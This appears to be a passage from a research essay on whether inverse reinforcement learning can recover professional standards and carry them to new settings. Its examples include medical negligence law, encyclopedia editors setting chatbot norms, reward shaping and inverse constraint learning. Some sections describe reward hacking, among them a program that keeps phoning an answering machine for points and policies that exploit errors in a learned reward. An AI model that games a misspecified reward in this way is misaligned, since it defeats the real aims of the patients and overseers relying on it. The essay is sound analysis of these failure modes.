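For decades, critics complained that judges left that decision to the doctors. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995) argued that courts should firmly reassert control over what doctors owe their patients. The House of Lords went some way towards this two years later, in a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after his breathing failed. Experts disagreed about whether a doctor should have put a tube into his airway. As Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* explains, Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a judge must consider whether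 a body of medical opinion is logical. He found the opinion supporting the doctor logical, and the claim failed. Courts rarely reject professional opinion on this ground, according to Gatehouse Chambers (2023).

Whether the profession sets the standard also depends on the question. Since 2015, a doctor's duty to tell patients about the risks of treatment has depended on what would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, not on *Bolam*. But in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied the *Bolam* test to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who later died, because she did not think they suited his case. A responsible body of opinion supported her, so she was not negligent, even if other responsible doctors would have offered the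 drugs.

Negligence law sets a minimum, and a profession may expect more of its members. Still, the cases treat what a profession does and whether that practice is justified as separate questions, which IRL tends to merge. Records of conduct are good evidence on the first question. Hand and Browne-Wilkinson both treated common practice as important evidence, but they kept the power to ask whether it was justified, which can't be determined by collecting more records of the same practice.

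A recovered reward could help with that second question by making the trade-off explicit. e-lawresources' *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* explains that giving the relaxant drug carried a very small risk of death, while withholding it carried a small risk of fractures. If those risks were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, a doctor who withheld the drug for medical reasons would be treating one death as at least 20 times as bad as one fracture, and a doctor who gave the drug would be treating a death as at most 20 times as bad. A judge or a panel of colleagues could then discuss whether either view is defensible.

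### Norms that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, not with one user's preferences. On this view, judgements about which answer is better are data from which a machine can learn an approximation of a standard such as harmlessness, rather than evidence of a "true reward function" in anybody's head.

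How a researcher should treat the surgeons' disagreement depends on the goal. There may be two right answers if the researcher wants to recover what each surgeon wants. But if the goal is to find out what a good surgeon should do, both groups' choices are evidence, and both groups could be wrong.

Treatment records cannot reveal such norms, because two groups that respect each other's judgement may leave the same records as two groups that consider each other negligent. Records of how colleagues react to each other are more informative. Surgeons who refer patients to the other group for a second opinion probably consider the difference acceptable, while surgeons who report the other group to a regulator do not. This is the enforcement test again, and with enough such records a program might learn which norms a profession enforces.

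An IRL model that learned which standards a profession enforces still could not learn whether the profession should enforce them. Colleagues may punish a doctor for challenging a bad custom, and may ignore discrimination that they all practise. People can expose such failures by arguing about reasons, and these arguments sometimes appear in letters, reviews and disciplinary hearings, but most IRL methods use only situations and actions.

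A program's role can also be new. A cardiologist need not mention a treatment that she reasonably considers unsuitable, but a program that advises patients might have a duty to tell them that responsible doctors disagree. Demonstrations by cardiologists would not settle whether it has that duty, because cardiologists have a different job.

### Editors negotiating a standard

A Nordic online encyclopedia faced this problem when it developed a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. Its editors normally check text before publication, but nobody could check every answer the chatbot wrote on demand. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops in which senior editors worked out what the answers should be like.

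At the first meeting, in late 2025, four editors criticised a prototype and said they wanted reliable sources and a tone that suited younger readers. They seemed to know the right tone, but they could not describe it precisely enough for anyone to build it into the system.

The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore began with editing. Each of four editors, three of whom had attended the first workshop, chose three of 20 answers that the prototype had given to real users and edited them in advance. They then explained their changes to the group, which drew up a list of values and rules and settled the conflicts between them. One user had asked about train departures, and the chatbot described the history and geography of the stations before saying that it was the wrong service to ask. The editors wanted the conclusion first. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate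 but left out context that readers needed to avoid a prejudiced conclusion.

Next the researchers showed the editors four deliberately unsuitable answers. One told a story in the style of popular science, and another used emojis and the language of social media. The editors had to justify every correction by a rule on their list or change the list. They found little wrong with the information but objected strongly to the tone. One editor warned against trying "to crawl into the reader's head".

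These answers led the editors to state limits they had not put into words before, although they had discussed style at both workshops. The final standard had five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and twelve rules, including bans on addressing the reader directly and on figurative language. The developers then replaced the chatbot's conversational style with an impersonal one that opens with a summary.

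This approach suits professional disagreement better than any of the algorithms above, because people can change their minds when they hear a colleague's reasons. But this also means that the editors at the workshop partly created the standard they were meant to discover. Four other editors might have produced different rules. All the editors at the first workshop helped to train new editors, so they were probably closer to the official line than most of their colleagues. A list of twelve rules will also omit some of the standard, as written rubrics do. Enni and colleagues call their list a starting point for regular revision. They do not report whether editors or readers preferred the new answers.

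IRL could make such meetings more productive. A researcher could fit separate rewards to groups of professionals, find the cases where the rewards differ most, and ask the groups to discuss those cases. The surgeons would then argue about particular patients and could see each group's implied trade-off.

Someone would still have to decide who takes part and whether their conclusions are binding. At the encyclopedia, the managers considered trustworthiness essential but thought accessibility at least as important, and they were more willing than the editors to relax the formal style. The managers also owned the project and could override the standard without the editors' consent. Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors could influence the system but had no power over it.

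## When does a recovered standard hold in new circumstances?

Even if a profession agrees on whose conduct to learn from, and IRL finds a reward function that explains that conduct, the function can fail when the work changes.

In a hypothetical hospital, a doctor who is worried about a patient can phone a specialist or send an electronic request. A specialist who is phoned comes to the bedside within the hour, but nobody reads the requests. The doctor values the specialist's review of the patient at 10 points, and contacting a specialist by either route subtracts 1 point. IRL finds a reward function that gives 9 points for phoning and none for the review. The hospital then reorganises so that calls reach an answering machine and a specialist comes within an hour of an electronic request.

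| | Doctor's real reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital: phone | 9 | 9 |
| Old hospital: send a request | −1 | −1 |
| Old hospital: do neither | 0 | 0 |
| New hospital: phone | −1 | 9 |
| New hospital: send a request | 9 | −1 |
| New hospital: do neither | 0 | 0 |

In the old hospital, each choice has the same total under both reward functions, so no record of the doctor's choices there could distinguish between them. In the new hospital, a program that follows the learned reward will phone, but nobody will come. The patient will still be waiting, so the program will phone again for another 9 points.

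The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, which moves credit between steps without changing the best policy. Here a reviewed patient has a potential of 10 and an unreviewed patient has 0. Shaping adds 10 points when the patient gets a review and takes them away at the next step. But the learned reward gives the 10 points for the phone call, which led to a review only under the old dynamics. If the program received them only when a review took place, the shaping would be harmless in any hospital.

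Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the problem. If each action has one certain result, T(s,a), a shaped reward that depends on the situation and the action is

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

This formula includes the old dynamics, T. When an action starts to lead to different states, the extra terms no longer cancel, and the best policy can change.

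### Separating the goal from the old dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a reward function *disentangled* if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. To find one, their version of adversarial IRL learns a sum of two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping. After training, the researcher discards h and keeps g as the reward. Because g depends only on the situation, it must assign points for something about the patient, such as having had a review, rather than for the act of phoning.

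Fu and colleagues state three conditions under which g equals the true reward plus a constant, and therefore works under any dynamics. The true reward must depend only on the situation, and so must the learned reward. The dynamics must also join every situation to every other through a chain of links, where two situations are linked if some situation can lead directly to either of them.

Professional standards often fail to meet the first condition. The doctor in the example dislikes bothering a colleague regardless of the outcome, and many professionals regard some acts, such as lying to a patient, as wrong in themselves. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the situation, so the guarantee would no longer hold if g depended on the action.

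Meeting the condition on the dynamics also doesn't guarantee that a recovered standard will hold in new circumstances. If every treatment gave a patient the same chances of each outcome, all the outcomes would be linked, as the condition requires, but we couldn't tell from the doctor's choices which outcome the doctor preferred. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that some dynamics satisfy the condition but don't yield a transferable reward.

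Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a replacement condition. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another when the expert acts, and let I be the identity matrix. With n situations, P − I must have rank n − 1, meaning that only one of its rows is redundant. The condition applies as the discount factor approaches 1. They show that a table filled in at random will almost certainly satisfy it when n is large. But a hospital's table is not random, and if discharge and death are both final, each gives P − I a row of zeros, so its rank is at most n − 2 and the condition fails.

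Fu and colleagues' experiments were encouraging, though their experts were programs trained on a known reward. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers then moved the wall. Only the method whose reward depended solely on the situation reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could also depend on the action favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In a harder test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Under a policy trained on the situation-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the intact robot with GAIL scored −59. However, restricting the reward to situations can lower scores when nothing changes. On another simulated runner, the situation-only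 reward led to a score of 892, while an unrestricted one led to 1,840.

Zhang and colleagues report that several later studies found poor transfer with adversarial IRL. They attribute this to instability in the reinforcement learning, not to the method itself, and recommend using one training algorithm to learn the reward and a different one to apply it.

### Demonstrations from two different places

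A researcher could also observe doctors in both versions of the hospital. In the new version, they would send electronic requests, which would rule out a reward of 9 points for phoning. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under two sets of dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ in the right way, and later work explains how different they have to be.

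Records of a noisy expert in one hospital cannot rule out potential shaping under that hospital's dynamics. Records from two hospitals leave open only the changes to the reward that make no difference to behaviour in either. Adding a constant to every reward is always one of them. With unlimited records, the hospitals are different enough if there are no others, which is true when

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2n − 1.

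P⁰ and P¹ are the two sets of transition probabilities, and E is a matrix that assigns each situation's potential to every action in that situation.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this yes-or-no test is unreliable when records are limited. In their example, the expert prefers one of two situations. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect on what happens next, so the behaviour there is perfectly consistent with the opposite goal. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. This pair of environments passes the test, but the opposite goal still explains the behaviour in both almost perfectly. A program trained on that opposite goal does badly in a third environment, where actions matter.

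Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference as an angle. The harmless changes for each environment form a flat surface in the space of all possible rewards. The two surfaces always share the line of constants, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The next smallest, called the *second principal angle* or θ₂, indicates how different the environments are. Suppose the learned reward makes the experts in both environments look optimal to within ε̂. In any new environment, the policy it produces will then fall short of the best one by at most

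ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem and on how random the expert's choices are. With the other quantities fixed, an angle of 10 degrees allows an error about 33 times as large as an angle of 60 degrees.

They also prove that a reward recovered from demonstrations in a single environment carries over to new dynamics close enough to the original, as measured by the largest angle between the two surfaces.

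These guarantees are very loose. For a maximum entropy expert, one factor in the limit is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four treatments and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and that the results describe the worst case. In their experiments, one expert moved across a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind. As predicted, stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward worked better in a south wind.

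The theorem assumes that both experts share a reward, which is a more serious difficulty for professional standards. Hospitals that organise specialist reviews differently may also disagree about which patients need a review. The algorithm would have to attribute that disagreement to the different dynamics, and would infer a reward that neither hospital follows.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

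If demonstrations are expensive, it matters which settings they come from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for choosing them:

1. Collect demonstrations in each available setting in turn until there are enough for a rough estimate of the reward.
2. For each setting, calculate how much the best behaviour there would change if each uncertain part of the reward were different.
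3. Collect the next demonstrations in the setting that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain.
4. Estimate the reward again and return to step 2.

A setting where every plausible reward leads to the same behaviour has nothing to add, however many demonstrations it could supply.

They prove an upper limit on the largest shortfall in any of the available settings. After the warm-up in step 1, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this limit. The number of settings affects only the length of the warm-up. If a researcher instead keeps visiting every setting in turn, the limit in their analysis grows with the number of settings, because most visits may go to settings where there is nothing left to learn.

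A setting outside the available ones introduces a second source of error. If the new setting depends on a part of the reward that none of the available settings can reveal, more demonstrations from those settings will not help.

In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of ten random environments, collected 100 demonstrations from each set, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The last column gives results for training environments of which some were much more alike than others.

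| Method | Training environments evenly different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method of choosing | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

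The last two rows conflict with the usual argument for IRL. When both methods were trained in only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour. Training in several environments helped far more than choosing them cleverly, at least when the environments differed from each other by similar amounts.

In a second experiment, the method chose among 100 mazes with 49 squares each. Without a warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100, but the guarantee does not cover this version. With a warm-up, the method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. Villin and colleagues suspect that the warm-up was longer than necessary.

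The method often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. Similarly, a researcher might learn something from what doctors do when the treatment they would normally choose is unavailable.

A researcher who can afford records from only three hospitals could use this calculation to choose them, even though the researcher can't rearrange the hospitals themselves. It would require good estimates of the dynamics in each hospital, a known list of features, and a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead gives a guarantee for moving from one setting to a particular new one known in advance, but Villin and colleagues point out that the original records must cover the situations that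 arise in the new setting.

### Unwritten prohibitions

Some professional standards are prohibitions that nobody has thought to write down. For example, no competent nurse would send a confused patient home alone at night. The only evidence of such a rule in a record of good work is the absence of violations.

*Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the rule from what is missing. It usually assumes that the expert's goal is known and looks for behaviour that would have served the goal well but that the expert avoided. A typical algorithm repeats two steps:

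1. Train a policy to pursue the goal without entering any situation currently marked as forbidden. At first, nothing is.
2. Compare the situations that this policy enters with the ones the experts enter, and mark as forbidden those that only the policy enters.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that learning a constraint from demonstrations recovers the set of all situations from which breaking the expert's rule has become unavoidable, rather than the rule itself. Control engineers call this set a *backward reachable tube*.

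A driver heading straight for a tree, with no room to steer, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a lorry at 4.

| Speed | Car's stopping distance | Lorry's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

Car and lorry drivers both follow the rule "don't hit the tree". A careful car driver will never be 20 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second, because a crash would then be certain. The algorithm therefore learns a minimum distance from the tree at that speed, which is 25 metres when it learns from car drivers and 50 metres when it learns from lorry drivers, even though their rule is the same.

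The proof has two parts. An expert who avoids failure and an expert who avoids every situation that leads inevitably to failure behave identically, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the experts visit every other situation at least occasionally, the only situations missing from their records are the ones where failure has become inevitable, and a perfect algorithm will mark exactly those.

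Qadri and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The more agile version had stronger steering and a wider range of speeds. With about 200 combinations of start and destination, the learned constraints resembled the backward reachable tubes calculated separately. For the agile vehicle, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because they mostly studied agile systems.

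Transferring a rule between vehicles causes different problems depending on the direction. A car that follows the lorry's rule is safe but keeps twice the distance it needs. If a lorry follows the car's rule, it may crash, because with 30 metres left at 20 metres per second it still obeys the rule but can no longer stop in time. The crash happens only if the program checks the rule one moment at a time. A program that plans ahead using the lorry's braking ability would predict that it was about to break the rule and start braking at 50 metres. The lorry needs exactly that distance, so the example does not support Qadri and colleagues' further argument that a rule learned from a moderately agile vehicle would make a clumsier one too cautious.

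Doctors make the same distinction between a failure and the point after which it can't be prevented. The clinician who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward function suggested that a doctor might act at a blood pressure of 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. The right threshold depends on how quickly the unit can respond, so one learned in a large teaching hospital could be dangerously low for a small hospital that has to send for help.

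One possible remedy is to learn a rule for each of several vehicles and forbid only what all the rules forbid. For the car and the lorry at 20 metres per second, this leaves the car's minimum distance of 25 metres. Adding vehicles with better brakes would bring the minimum closer to zero, as in the real rule. Qadri and colleagues leave this to future work.

Rules about the order of events may transfer better than a map of forbidden places. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one task, a robot must insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact. Their program generates candidate rules by combining and mutating earlier ones, and searches for short rules that every demonstration satisfies but earlier policies often break. It then trains a new policy to obey the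 best rule and repeats the search.

In four simulated tasks, Cho and colleagues' method broke the true rules less often than earlier methods. They then used the peg rule on a real robot, which successfully inserted the peg into a tilted hole that had not appeared in the demonstrations. A rule about contact between peg and hole still makes sense when the hole tilts, but a rule about the peg's coordinates might not. The program could find the contact rule only because somebody had measured contact, so the method, like IRL, depends on having the right features.

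Many methods learn what is forbidden by letting a policy break the rule during training, which no hospital could allow. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their method learns from them how the system responds to actions, then generates small changes to the expert's actions that would have served the goal better. Because the expert didn't make these changes, the method treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed records.

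This reasoning works only if the stated goal is complete. A doctor may pass up a faster treatment because it is painful, not because anything forbids it. If the goal omits pain, the program will infer a prohibition where the doctor was making a trade-off, and it may then rule out the treatment even for a patient who urgently needs it.

### Carrying a standard of fairness to a new domain

The most ambitious transfer applies a standard to a different task. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a university admissions board known for fair decisions. They ask whether a program could infer how the board balances fairness against accuracy and apply the same balance elsewhere.

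Their method adapts Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to decisions with two possible answers. The features are measures of accuracy and fairness. *Demographic parity*, for example, is 1 minus the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. *Equal opportunity* is the same measure, but includes only people who qualify. The reward is a weighted sum such as

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × demographic parity + w₃ × equal opportunity.

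A decision-maker who weights demographic parity half as much as accuracy will give up one point of accuracy for any gain of more than two points in parity. That ratio can be applied to a population where the available trade-offs are quite different.

The records include who turned out to qualify, which the decision-maker did not know. Given that information, IRL would treat every honest mistake as deliberate. Blandin and Kash prevent this by requiring the program to make the same decision about people who differ only in that outcome.

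The researchers tested the method on four "experts", all of which were existing fairness algorithms. In one test, the experts predicted the incomes of people in Massachusetts, and the method used the inferred weights to train a new classifier for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. The researchers also trained each expert directly on Mississippi data. On most measures, the new classifier came closer to the Mississippi-trained expert than a copy of the Massachusetts decisions did. It did slightly worse than the copy on two measures for two of the experts. Those measures depend on the decisions in a way that the method cannot represent.

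Next they took weights from predictions of people's incomes and used them to predict house values in Boston. The copying program could not do this because the two datasets describe different things. For the two experts designed to achieve demographic parity and equal opportunity, the new classifiers performed very similarly to experts trained on the housing data, but the match was looser for the other two experts.

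These results show that a balance between known measures can hold in a new domain. They are weaker evidence about tacit standards, because Blandin and Kash knew each algorithm's objective, and two of the four objectives were already on the list of features. They also tried several lists before choosing the most reliable one. In some cases their classifiers were fairer than the expert, which they consider a strength, but a method meant to recover the expert's standard should match it.

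Even if the balance carries over to new data, it may not be appropriate there. The groups were White and non-White people in the income data, but districts with a larger or smaller share of Black residents in the housing data. The same weight on "parity" therefore protects individuals in one case and neighbourhoods in the other, and an admissions board that accepted protecting individuals might reject protecting neighbourhoods.

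### Optimising harder than any expert

A program can also create new circumstances itself. Doctors choose among treatments they know and stop when the result is good enough. A program that searches for the highest possible score may reach situations that no doctor ever produced, where the reward has not been tested against any records.

The formula 2 × mean − systolic − 20 perfectly fitted three patients of a doctor who cared only about getting mean blood pressure up to 70, and none of those patients scored more than 10. Maximizing the formula, however, means raising the mean pressure while lowering the systolic pressure. A mean of 105 with a systolic pressure of 115 scores 75, although the doctor's real reward is still 10. Pressures that close together can be a sign that the heart is pumping very little blood with each beat. Doctors would never aim for such pressures, so their records would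 contain no cases that contradict the formula.

Searching more plans makes this worse even if the errors in the reward are random. Suppose every untried plan is really worth 5 points, and the learned reward for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The program will pick the plan whose value is most overestimated. On average, that plan will score about 8 if the program searches 10 plans and about 11.5 if it searches 1,000, but it will still be worth only 5.

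*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network on the true reward for each step taken by an expert policy, which is far more information than IRL has. The network's scores closely matched the true reward in the training environment, but it had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, its scores were wrong and would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal. In another changed environment, the scores were also distorted but the resulting policy was still good, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that a learned reward is right.

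Methods such as Christiano and colleagues' train a policy and a reward function together, and researchers usually report how well that policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward function and used it to train a new policy from scratch, a test most researchers had skipped. The comparisons used to learn the reward function came from a known reward, so inconsistent judges could not explain any failure.

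In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original policy trained between batches of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the learned reward function. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the comparisons were between clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the same number of comparisons covered a much wider range. The researchers suspect that a reward function trained almost entirely on good running guides an untrained policy poorly.

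A different cause appeared in a small environment with two rooms, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the learned reward function sometimes gave places there a very high score by accident. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward functions solved the problem, because the functions rarely made the same mistake in the same place. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

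These experiments used simple tasks and comparisons rather than demonstrations, but the records of competent professionals are lopsided in the same way. The danger may be greater in IRL because nobody can ask for a comparison of two bad plans.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct an imperfect reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps. This suggests that a hospital would have to retest its old reward function before using a more powerful system to train for longer.

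### Testing a reward before using it

Researchers usually hold back some patients to test a reward function. To test whether it transfers, they should hold back whole settings. In the phone example, both reward functions would predict the choices of every held-back doctor in the old hospital, but a few decisions from the new hospital would show which one is wrong. Someone with records from five hospitals could learn a reward function from four and test it on the fifth, repeating this with each hospital held back in turn. If the predictions failed, either the reward does not transfer or the hospitals have different standards. Accurate predictions would be stronger evidence of transfer if the held-back hospital worked very differently from the others.

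The experiments on fragile rewards suggest two more tests. Researchers can train several new policies from scratch to check whether they behave alike, and continue training well beyond the usual point to see whether behaviour gets worse. Both tests are easy to run in a simulator but impossible to run on patients, so in medicine the results will depend on how realistic the simulator is.

A mathematical measure of the distance between two reward functions can also warn of trouble. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if d is the distance between the true and learned rewards, ignoring differences due to shaping, then

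(σ/2)d² ≤ shortfall ≤ d²/(2η).

The shortfall is how much worse the policy from the learned reward performs. A small distance therefore guarantees good performance, and a large one guarantees some loss. But the distance depends on the dynamics, because shaping depends on them. In the phone example, the distance between the two reward functions is zero in the old hospital and large in the new one. A researcher who calculated the distance using the old dynamics would conclude that the learned reward was perfect.

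Nobody knows the true reward for real professionals, so researchers can't compare an inferred reward against it. They can measure the distance between rewards inferred from different hospitals, or from repeated runs on the same records. If two rewards are far apart under the new dynamics, at least one is wrong. If they are close, both may be right, or they may share an error, such as a missing feature.

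Experts can help decide between the candidate rewards. A researcher could find cases in the new setting where the rewards lead to different actions and ask several professionals what they would do. The researcher could also show them what a program trained on each reward plans to do. A doctor who saw the program phoning an answering machine for the sixth time would know something was wrong without having to state a standard. This check is weaker when the circumstances are also new to the experts, because their answers may be guesses.

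Asking practitioners is also the only one of these tests that can reveal a change in the standard. During a severe shortage of ventilators, doctors may accept ways of choosing between patients that they would have condemned a month earlier. A reward function learned before the shortage would score those decisions as mistakes. The records alone can't show whether the profession has adopted a new standard or is failing to meet its old one.
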